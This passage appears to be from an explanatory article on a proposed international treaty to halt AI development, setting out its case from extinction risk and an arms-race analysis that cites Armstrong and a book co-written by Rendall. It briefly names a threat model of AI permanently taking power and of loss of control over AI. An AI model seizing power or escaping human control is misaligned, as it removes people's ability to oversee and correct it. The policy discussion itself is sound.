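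The treaty's case for a halt is that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because societies already take strict precautions against far less likely accidents that would kill far fewer people. This argument doesn't depend on extinction being nearly certain or on humanity having a billion-year future. The case also repeats Armstrong's contrast between wars and biological attacks made worse by AI, which humanity could probably survive, and AI that permanently took power, which it might not. The treaty would still allow force as a last resort, but the United States and China, both nuclear powers, would have joined it, so it is much less dangerous than a policy of striking either of them.

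The proposal acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. No halt was in force in late 2026, and the American government was emphasising competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Rendall co-wrote, quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and warns that a race could cause both a war and a loss of control over AI. A country that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, and developers in a hurry would take less care over safety. If so, an agreement to slow the race would reduce both dangers, so governments don't have to choose which one to accept.
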